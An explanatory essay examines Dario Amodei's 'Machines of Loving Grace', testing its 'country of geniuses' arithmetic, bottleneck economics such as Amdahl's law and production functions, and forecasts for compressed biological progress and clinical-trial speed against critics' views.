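# Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace": the country of geniuses and the compressed 21st century

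## What does the essay mean by "powerful AI" and a "country of geniuses"?

*Machines of Loving Grace* is an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. It describes what the world could look like five to ten years after very capable AI arrives, if its development goes well. Amodei focuses on five areas where he expects the largest direct gains in human life: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He has worked professionally in the first two and calls himself an informed amateur in development economics. He describes the essay's claims as guesses, any of which "could very easily be wrong".

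Amodei was better known for warning about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news column, describes him as "one of the most vocal moguls about AI risk". In the essay he gives several reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about benefits. He thinks market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do, so working on the risks makes more difference. He also thinks a company that praises its own product sounds like a propagandist. He dislikes the prophetic tone of some AI leaders, and he thinks science-fiction trappings make readers take the whole subject less seriously. He wrote the essay despite these concerns because he believes people need something to work towards as well as something to fear. He says he worries about the risks because they stand between humanity and a very good future. Readers may still want to discount his forecast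 of AI's benefits because his company sells AI, even though he acknowledges the problem.

The essay's title comes from a poem by the American writer Richard Brautigan. According to the Brautigan Archives' *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, the collection of that name appeared in San Francisco in April 1967, in 1,500 copies that the publisher gave away. In *All Watched Over by Machines*, Brautigan imagines a "cybernetic meadow" where mammals and computers live in harmony, and ends with people freed from their labours and back among the animals, under the machines' care. Readers have long asked whether he meant it. In *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, a New York Times interview of February 2026, the columnist Ross Douthat told Amodei that the ending sounded dystopian to him. Amodei replied that some people read the poem as ironic, which he thought was reasonable, and that he had been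 aware of the ambiguity. He wondered whether the good ending might be quite close to some of the subtler bad ones.

The essay assumes that powerful AI arrives reasonably soon and that things go right. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, allowed that it might take much longer, and then set the question of timing aside. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the essay mostly good in *AI #86* and explained that the second assumption includes years of relative normality, with the problems of controlling AI and aligning it (making it pursue the goals its makers intend) already solved. Because the essay assumes a good outcome, it is not evidence that AI will go well. Someone who sees a one in three chance of disaster could still accept every forecast in it as a description of what happens if disaster is avoided.

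### The six properties

Amodei avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he finds imprecise and full of hype. He uses "powerful AI" instead, and his five-to-ten-year forecast starts when it arrives. He expects it to resemble today's large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, though it might combine several models or use a different design. He then lists six properties it would have.

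Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He uses "smarter" to mean better at general problem-solving, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

The second property is access to everything a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. This lets the system do more than give advice in a chat window. It can order materials, direct an experiment, or give and take instructions. Amodei also wants it to do all of this better than the most capable humans in the world. That is a higher standard than expertise in one field, since a Nobel laureate in chemistry may be bad at running a team.

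Third, it can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, as a good employee would, asking questions when it needs to. Fourth, it has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design new ones for itself.

The last two properties involve running many copies of the model at once. The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups of them trained further for particular jobs. Amodei summarizes all the properties together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

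Amodei gives no test for whether a system meets this definition. The phrase "most relevant fields" is open to interpretation, and a real system could have some of the properties fully and others only partly. Careful people could therefore disagree about whether powerful AI has arrived and the essay's timeline has begun.

### What a million fast copies amount to

Developers could run millions of copies of the model on the chips they used to train it. During training, a very large number of chips spend months passing text through the model and adjusting it. When training ends, those chips are free, and each copy needs only a tiny share of them. Amodei says the figure of millions matches the computer clusters projected for about 2027, but he doesn't show the calculation.

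We can roughly estimate how many copies of a model its training cluster could run. Models handle text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word, and by a common rule of thumb, learning from a token takes three times as much computation as producing one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days, or a trillion a day. The same chips could then produce about three trillion a day. A copy that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds produces about 2.9 million tokens a day, so the cluster could run about a million copies. This estimate doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run. In practice, the number would be lower because chips work less efficiently when they produce tokens one after another, though a bigger cluster would raise it.

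Amodei bases the speed range on the AI systems of 2024, which he estimates read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about 20. A person reading 250 words a minute takes two minutes to read a 500-word page, 60 times as long. Typing the page at 40 words a minute takes twelve and a half minutes, about 37 times as long. Both ratios fall within his range. But reading and writing speed is only a proxy for speed of thought, and a model that writes thirty pages of working before it answers loses much of its speed advantage.

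As an illustration, subject to those cautions, one million copies at 10 times human speed would do the thinking of 10 million people. At 100 times, they would do the thinking of 100 million, and "100 million geniuses" is the figure Amodei used with Douthat. A single copy would do a year's worth of human thinking in about five weeks at 10 times human speed, and in under four days at 100 times.

Multiplying copies by speed, though, doesn't show how quickly a group can finish a given task. A million copies at 10 times human speed and 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed both equal 10 million people, but the smaller, faster group would finish a long proof ten times sooner if each line depended on the one before. Extra copies would only let a group work on more proofs at once. Amodei uses the term "serial dependence" for this constraint, where one discovery has to be finished before the next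 can begin.

Thinking faster helps little when the steps involve the physical world. An experiment might take twenty rounds, each designed from the results of the last and each requiring a day of thought and two weeks of growing cells. A person would need 300 days. A model that thinks 100 times faster would cut each day of thought to about 15 minutes but would still wait 280 days for the cells. The other 999,999 copies could run other experiments, or try several designs in each round and perhaps need fewer rounds, but they could not use the results of a round before it was over.

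The geniuses would be copies of one model, so unlike the people of a real country, they would all have the same training. If the model has a false belief about some protein, or never thinks of a certain approach, most of the copies will probably share the fault, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. When *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, their averaged opinion is as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. At a correlation of only 0.1, a million copies are equivalent to about ten independent judges, and at 0.01 to about a hundred. This applies to questions of judgement, such as which of several drug candidates looks best. It matters much less when the copies are doing separate jobs, or when an experiment or a formal proof can catch the mistake.

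Amodei's answer is that the copies can vary. His definition includes specialised groups, and he agreed with Douthat that it helps to have copies that differ a little in training or try different problems. Later in the same interview, he treated sameness as an advantage, saying that millions of deployed agents with identical, fixed settings are like one person, which keeps their alignment constant. These two aims are in tension, because the variety that helps research also gives a developer more distinct systems to vouch for.

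### The two extremes

Amodei first rejects two answers to the question of how fast such a country could change the world. One is the "Singularity", in which superior intelligence builds on itself, solves nearly every scientific and practical problem almost at once, and transforms the world in seconds or days. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Amodei accepts that AI will probably improve itself in something like this way, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because building hardware and running experiments will still take time.

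In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter saw no argument that AI progress would stop at the level of the best humans, and disagreed that much smarter systems would achieve little more. Amodei later told Douthat that the ceiling on useful intelligence is extremely high in chess or Go, but that the real world has many limiters. He doubted that a "machine God" would do much better than the 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology. He offers no measurement to support this intuition. If it is wrong, his timetable is too slow.

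Amodei finds the opposite extreme equally implausible. On that view, better-than-human intelligence would add very little because real-world data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress. He can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act as well as analyse. In a footnote, he says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised this view as a serious concern, though he doubts they fully hold it.

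Yglesias read the essay in draft, and Amodei credits him with one of its more hopeful points, that new medicines generally get used once they are developed. Two months before the essay appeared, Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, had complained that most AI "optimists" are really "superintelligence skeptics" who see AI as another turn of the Silicon Valley hype cycle. He appears not to have answered the essay directly, but he comes closest in a passage headed "Bottlenecks everywhere" in *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* (2025). He expects AI to reach office work first, which could make construction much more expensive by comparison, and he points out that AI will not solve the regulatory limits on housing in the places where people most want to live. In the same piece, he thought it possible that AI would overshadow many of today's political issues by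 2028. By February 2026, in Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, he was finding it hard to write good articles because he had no idea whether everything was about to change.

Cowen replied the month the essay came out, in a short post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). He agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, because he thought human imperfections and existing laws and institutions were more binding than Amodei does. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at a conference the same year, he argued that more intelligence makes every other constraint bind harder. He roughly estimated that government, health care, education and the non-profit sector make up about half of the American economy, and he expected them to need something like 30 years to adapt. He also pointed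 out that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, even though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

Patel asked whether an organisation with a thousand times as many of its best people would really grow no faster. Cowen answered that success depends on a rare bundle of traits in which IQ is not especially important. When Patel suggested that AI could have the other traits too, Cowen granted that it would be conscientious as well as smart, and estimated that the whole effect would be about half a percentage point of extra economic growth a year. That is much more than "very little", because over 40 years it would make an economy about a fifth larger than otherwise.

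He also told Patel that a drug that would have taken 20 years might now take ten, with clinical trials and regulation still to come at the end. That is a doubling of speed, while Amodei's forecast for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, is a tenfold increase. But Cowen's figure measures the time one drug takes, and Amodei's measures the number of advances that arrive in a decade. With enough copies of the AI working in parallel, the number of advances could in principle rise tenfold even if the time per drug only halved.

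## How does the "marginal returns to intelligence" framework work?

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to work out what lies between the two extremes. Economists call the inputs to an activity, such as labour, land and capital, its factors of production. The marginal return to a factor is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays fixed. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. An air force with 100 planes and 100 pilots gains little from hiring another 50 pilots, because the number of planes is now the limiting factor. Planes and pilots are complements, which means that each makes the other more useful, so adding only one soon stops helping.

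Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem needs little besides intelligence. A doctor testing whether a drug prevents dementia also needs patients, and has to wait while they age.

### The five limiting factors

Amodei offers a list of five things that limit intelligence or complement it, and he calls the list a guess.

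The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and communication with people is slow. Some steps also can't start until earlier ones finish. Together, these delays may give a large project such as a cancer cure a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

Another factor is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The shortage varies by field. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics", where few observations conflict with existing theory, and expect AI tools to bring different returns in each.

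Amodei's third factor is intrinsic complexity, meaning that some systems are inherently unpredictable. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity, which is chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement starts with an error *e* and errors grow at a rate *λ*, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance *E*, at time *T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*E*/*e*). The forecasting horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of precision. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days to the forecast, and a million times more precisely adds only about 20.

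Not everything complicated is chaotic, though. The economics writer Noah Smith points out on his blog Noahpinion that researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language with little success, and AI models then learned to produce language from data. He speculates that other subjects, perhaps plasma physics or parts of economics, also follow patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp but regular enough for AI to use. If he is right, some problems that look hopelessly complex will have high returns to intelligence, but it's hard to tell in advance which ones.

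The fourth factor is constraints from humans. Laws require clinical trials, people are slow to change their habits, and governments are hard to steer. An AI that shares human values would not want to break laws or harm people to get around these obstacles. Amodei says nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators work well but have had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears.

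Finally, physical laws limit what intelligence can achieve. Nothing travels faster than light and, as Amodei puts it, "pudding does not unstir". Chips can hold only so many transistors before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

### How the limits loosen

Most of these limits are firmer in the short run than in the long run. Biologists who must use live animals today might later get the same information from cells in a dish. Engineers can build a bigger accelerator. Governments can reform clinical trials, or better science can make trials smaller and cheaper. Amodei therefore expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to find more and more ways around them over time, although physical laws will remain absolute limits.

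Smith gives an example of how a shortage of data might ease. Rivals can't copy the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines, because the know-how consists of many small tricks, often unwritten, spread across its workforce. Smith imagines other manufacturers using smart glasses and sensors to record everything their workers do, and having AI suggest small improvements to test. The AI would need to process a lot of data quickly, but wouldn't need to be smarter than a person.

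Amodei doesn't say how long any of this takes. He calls the speed and order of these changes "the key question", but the framework doesn't determine either. The five factors are consistent with both a slow decade and a very fast one, so his forecasts depend on his judgement of each field.

### Two formulas

Amodei's essay contains no equations. Two standard formulas, which are additions to it here, make the idea more exact.

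The first is Amdahl's law, from computer science. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and AI speeds up the thinking *k* times while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

With AI that thinks 100 times faster, a project that is half thinking goes about twice as fast, and one that is 90% thinking goes about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make them only two and ten times as fast. In the earlier example of growing cells, thinking took 20 of the 300 days, so the gain was about 7%. For a project to go ten times as fast at *k* = 100, thinking would have to take up about 91% of its original time. However, the formula describes one project, and a country of geniuses could run many at once.

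Amodei has since applied the law to jobs himself, at a briefing in May 2026 reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He also cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. If AI does 90% of a job, he argued, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. The formula gives this result when *p* = 0.9 and *k* is very large. But the employer keeps all its workers only if customers want ten times as much of what they make. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could strain the economy and cause "big disruption".

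The second formula is a constant-elasticity production function, which economists use to describe how two inputs combine. Let *I* be intelligence and *P* be physical input, such as machines, materials and manual work. With equal weights, output is

*Y* = (½*I*^*ρ* + ½*P*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

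In a simple example, both inputs and output start at 1, and intelligence rises while physical input stays fixed. If the elasticity is one half, the formula becomes *Y* = 2/(1/*I* + 1/*P*), and even unlimited intelligence only doubles output. If the elasticity is 2, the formula becomes *Y* = (½√*I* + ½√*P*)². A hundredfold rise in intelligence multiplies output about 30 times, and output has no ceiling. People who agree on how good AI will become can therefore disagree enormously about its effects if they assume different elasticities.

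### What research on bottlenecks suggests

The economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) opens with Amodei's passage on marginal returns and builds a formal model of it. Jones treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In this model, the effect of AI depends on how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

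He estimates that machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. With an elasticity of one half, making these inputs infinitely productive would speed up progress only 2.25 times, even though laboratories could move money to the tasks that were still slow. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes or buildings, the speedup would be only 1.44 times.

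Progress speeds up much more when machines also take over work that people do now. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would go four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would go 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires them to take over roughly half. Benjamin Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where the work is nearly all thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development, which depends on experiments.

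Some evidence supports his choice of one half. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated the figure for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was about one half. But their study compared teams of different people, so it may not describe how people combine with AI. He also gives an example from his own work. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

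Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes a similar view of the whole economy. He thinks growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold everything else back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises a related model from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which he says implies output only 4% higher by 2040. In that model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. Coey argues that in practice companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. His argument resembles Amodei's point about the long run, and it is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent. But Coey admits that extending the model in such ways is much harder than suggesting it, so nobody yet has a figure for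 how much faster this research would remove the bottlenecks.

### The "intelligence saturation" model

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply the second formula to wages. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body or a person on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they take a lot of thought. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares the result to batting in baseball, where an infinitely smart brain would still have to work with the same arms.

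They assume that AI could eventually do every task in the intelligence sector, that workers can move freely between the sectors, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.6. No one has measured that elasticity directly. They took the figure from research on how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing.

Automation raises pay for physical work because abundant intelligence makes physical workers more productive, but it also lowers that pay because people who lose office work crowd into physical jobs. In the main simulation, which holds the amounts of AI and physical capital fixed, wages rise at first and fall as automation nears completion. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and then level off. If it doubles every two years and the sectors are substitutes, with an elasticity of 1.33, wages fall before full automation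 but can grow without limit afterwards.

The rise and fall of wages in the main simulation is weak evidence about what will happen, because Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the model's weights to produce that shape. When they raised the weight on the physical sector from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rose throughout. Doubling the physical capital made wages rise more steeply and peak higher. Under the model's assumptions, automation can't reduce wages unless the share of workers in physical jobs goes up, so a rise in that share is a useful warning sign.

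"Saturation" can also suggest a lower ceiling than the model has. If both sectors start at the same level and physical output stays fixed, then with an elasticity of 0.6 and a physical weight of 0.2, unlimited intelligence would multiply total output about 11 times. That would transform the economy even if growth then stopped. With equal weights, total output would less than triple.

Physical output might not stay fixed, either. The authors note that the price of industrial robots fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, far more slowly than the price of AI. A reader of Kording's article replied that if robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, better AI should speed up robotics too. Physical work would then be less of a bottleneck, and wages for it could fall as well.

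### Ranking the five areas

Amodei is most confident about biology and neuroscience, where he expects up to a century of progress in five to ten years. Experiments in these fields take time and good data are scarce, but he thinks clever new methods can overcome much of this.

Amodei is less confident about economic development. Economies are complex, and corruption, weak institutions and public distrust hinder it. He doubts that even powerful AI could plan a whole economy, and he doesn't think governments should let it. He is still hopeful, because some countries have gone from poor to rich through good decisions, which AI might help others make. He is most optimistic about health, and guesses that perhaps half of the benefits of AI-driven medicine could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

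Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace and democracy by default. The five limiting factors don't fully explain why. Intelligence could be extremely useful for propaganda, surveillance and war, but the return to one side depends on what its opponent has. If both sides have it, much of the advantage cancels out, which is why Amodei wants democracies to get ahead.

Amodei finds work and meaning the hardest area to predict. He expects people to stay economically useful for a while, even after powerful AI arrives. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so capable and cheap that society will need a new way to organise the economy.

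Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which the economies of poor countries grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per head, growth of 20% a year gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so ten years would nearly be enough, but getting there in five would take growth of about 45% a year.

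Population growth makes the target harder to reach. Amodei's 20% refers to total GDP, and the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year. If that continued, GDP per head would reach only about $9,700 after ten years. He also says much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the current American level of about $75,000 per head. To do that in ten years at 20% growth, a country would have to start at about $12,100. India, at roughly $2,700, would reach less than $17,000. These gains would still be much larger than those of the fastest-growing East Asian economies, whose 10% growth would take $2,000 to only about $5,200 in a decade.

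### Research or ordinary work?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that Amodei and other AI leaders expect too much of the economic benefit to come from research. They estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. American companies spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and only $1 trillion on research. Erdil and Barnett conclude that if AI can do human work in general, most of its economic value will come from ordinary jobs, because those jobs account for most wages.

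They also think research will be hard to automate. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was one of those six. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's job, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

Their figures are good evidence about where AI companies will earn their money, but weaker evidence against Amodei's forecasts. A cure for a common cancer could matter far more to people than its effect on GDP suggests. Research may also be easier to automate early than they think, because researchers are expensive and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, can do much more than abstract reasoning, though it would still have to wait for physical work.

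Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automated research would be very valuable, and would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. They disagree with Amodei mostly about proportions. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises a more direct problem for his vision. Even a country of geniuses would face barriers to putting its ideas into practice, and the world has already added a great many researchers. Kording and Marinescu cite research showing that each researcher has become less productive as their number has grown. A large enough increase in researchers could outweigh that decline, but ten times as many might not make ten times as much progress.

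### AI that improves itself

The other disputed step, in the essay's tenth footnote, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei plays down its effects, arguing that the returns to intelligence diminish and other factors eventually limit the pace of progress.

An obvious objection is that the limits on biology may not apply to AI research. A researcher testing a new training method doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. If AI can design, run and interpret such experiments itself, each generation of AI could quickly build a better one. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes this as almost the default story of AI progress, in which superintelligence in every field follows soon after AI automates AI research.

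But AI research has a physical bottleneck too, because experiments need computer chips. Erdil and Barnett consider a loop in which AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. They think this is about as likely as not if the loop needs only research effort, but unlikely if it also needs experiments. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that a similar figure for AI research would stop the loop before software became ten times as efficient. But they know of no good estimate for AI research, so the calculation rests on an analogy with manufacturing. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would be better evidence.

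The argument in footnote 10 could also hold even if AI rapidly improves itself. Amodei accepts that AI will keep getting smarter quickly, and his claim is about the effect on science outside AI. Amdahl's law supports him up to a point. If a project is 90% thinking, raising the speed of thought from 100 to 10,000 times human speed increases the overall speedup only from about 9.2 times to about 10. Much smarter AI would have a larger effect if it found ways to cut the other 10%, such as by replacing a slow experiment with an accurate simulation. Amodei expects AI to find such shortcuts over time, but he doesn't explain in the footnote why self-improvement wouldn't help it find them sooner.

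## Could AI fit a century of biology into five to ten years?

Amodei predicts that, with AI, biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He thinks medicine could in that time prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and prevent or cure most genetic disease. People would control their own weight, appearance and fertility, and might live to 150. He says he didn't use a rigorous method to make this list and that it will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

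Many biologists doubt that AI can do so much. They say AI might analyse their data better but can't improve the data, so "garbage in, garbage out". Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for analysing data. It would do nearly everything a biologist does, from designing experiments to inventing new methods.

He then guesses that more than half of biology's progress comes from a tiny number of major discoveries, about one a year. Most are ways to measure or alter living things precisely. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, optogenetics, which makes neurons fire when light hits them, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks such discoveries would come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

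Amodei gives several reasons to think AI could speed up major discoveries in biology. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes in general. Successful projects often start small, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue hundreds at once.

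Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat some of them to learn things they can't deduce. For a century of progress to happen in one year, too many things would have to work the first time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since that would need more parallel work rather than faster experiments.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from successes. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make another. CRISPR looks overdue only in hindsight, because biologists know of many other odd bacterial mechanisms, and nobody could have said in 1990 which was worth 25 years of attention.

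### Checking the numbers

Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace. Total progress speeds up by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times, so ten years would bring 55 years of progress, and five years would bring about 28. A tenfold speedup overall requires the other half to accelerate too. Amodei expects this because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. That is plausible for laboratory research, where one new method makes thousands of ordinary experiments possible, but less obvious for testing drugs on patients.

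Amodei expects both cancer deaths and new cases to fall by 95%. He starts from the fact that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. Over a century, that rate would cut deaths by 87%, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13, and a 95% cut would take 148 years. If AI delivered only 50 years of progress, deaths would fall by 64%. The trend in deaths is also little evidence about new cases.

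The lifespan forecast is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing early deaths. If 40% of a population died at age two and the rest at 65, life expectancy would be about 40. Saving all the children would raise it to 65 without any adult living longer. To reach 150, medicine would have to slow ageing, and the oldest person on record died at 122.

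Amodei acknowledges the difference but replies in a footnote that smooth trends in anything complex come from adding up very different components, so human science would probably find a way to continue this one. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The rat studies are better evidence than the trend because those drugs did extend maximum lifespan, though the results may not carry over to people. In another footnote, he concedes that we might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it, because nobody would yet have lived long enough to show it.

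### Can AI ask new questions?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was amazed by the essay when he first read it, but on a second reading much of it seemed like wishful thinking. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf agrees with Amodei that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, but he doubts that AI will make them if current trends continue. He was a straight-A student but considers himself a mediocre researcher, because he was good at finding answers and bad at questioning what he had learned. AI developers test their models on hard questions with known answers, which reward the same talent, so he expects "a country of yes-men on servers". Fortune (2025) reported that he finds mastering Go impressive but thinks inventing such a game is the bigger challenge.

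Wolf and Amodei both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei thinks the 25-year delay shows that biology had too few creative people making connections, while Wolf thinks the breakthrough came from asking whether a familiar thing could serve a completely different purpose. Both accounts can be true, but the two men disagree about whether models trained to give good answers will also learn to ask such questions.

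AI's mathematical results in 2026 settle only part of this. Wolf wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. AI has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Noah Smith describes in Noahpinion as an 87-year-old open problem. But Wolf had predicted that AI would soon find elegant proofs, and had said they wouldn't count because people had already posed the questions. Smith also expects that people will still have to tell AI what kind of mathematics to work on, and why.

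Biology may need less originality than Wolf's argument assumes. Scientists already wanted an easy way to edit genes and already knew about the relevant mechanism, but they hadn't connected the two. Millions of copies of a model could search every known mechanism for other possible uses. Most of the ideas would be useless, so choosing which to test would become the hard part. Wolf's other example, special relativity, supports him better, because Einstein had to reject an assumption that nearly everyone shared.

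An early version of the virtual biologist appeared in May 2025, when the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described an AI system called Robin. People chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, a cause of blindness, and did the laboratory work. Robin searched the literature, proposed a treatment strategy, suggested experiments and analysed the results. It identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped retinal cells in a dish clear away debris. Robin connected known facts in a new way, but finding a new use for an existing drug is a much smaller advance than inventing CRISPR, and the evidence came from cells rather than patients.

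### Are trials slow because most drugs barely work?

Even the best new treatment has to go through clinical trials, which usually have three phases that test safety and dose, then signs of benefit, then benefit in a large group. Amodei grants that bureaucracy slows trials, but he thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large trials to tell whether it is worth taking. Regulators approve very effective treatments much faster. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He assumes that a very good drug could take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs in trials at once.

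Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview with Patel. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Better drugs would fail less often, but hospitals would still have to recruit patients, and doctors would still have to wait for the disease to run its course.

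Her main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Rats that have had their ovaries removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and results in these rats predict unusually well how a drug will work in people. As a result, about 84% of final-phase osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 patients for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

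This example shows that a high chance of success doesn't make trials quick. But Amodei's essay argues that drugs with very large effects can be tested faster, and simple statistics support him. Suppose 1% of patients on existing treatment have a fracture each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a new drug that prevents 30% of those fractures, a trial needs about 9,600 patients for three years. If the drug prevented all of them, about 1,600 patients for one year would be enough. His timetable therefore depends on AI finding drugs that work far better than today's, not just more drugs that pass trials.

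Safety testing is a separate constraint on speed. To be 95% confident that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case, however well the drug works. They must also follow patients for five years to find a side effect that takes that long to appear. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, warns that even a sophisticated model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

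The COVID vaccines are a favourable case, because the virus was spreading so fast that trials could count enough infections within months. At the other extreme is ageing, where Teslo points out that proving a longer healthy life could mean following large numbers of people for decades. Researchers can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint instead, an early sign such as bone density that predicts the outcome patients care about. AI could help find such signs, and Amodei thinks reliable markers of ageing may be what the lifespan forecast needs most. But Teslo says that qualifying bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. The science was ready, but the data was scattered among companies, and nobody had much incentive to pay for a measure that everyone could use.

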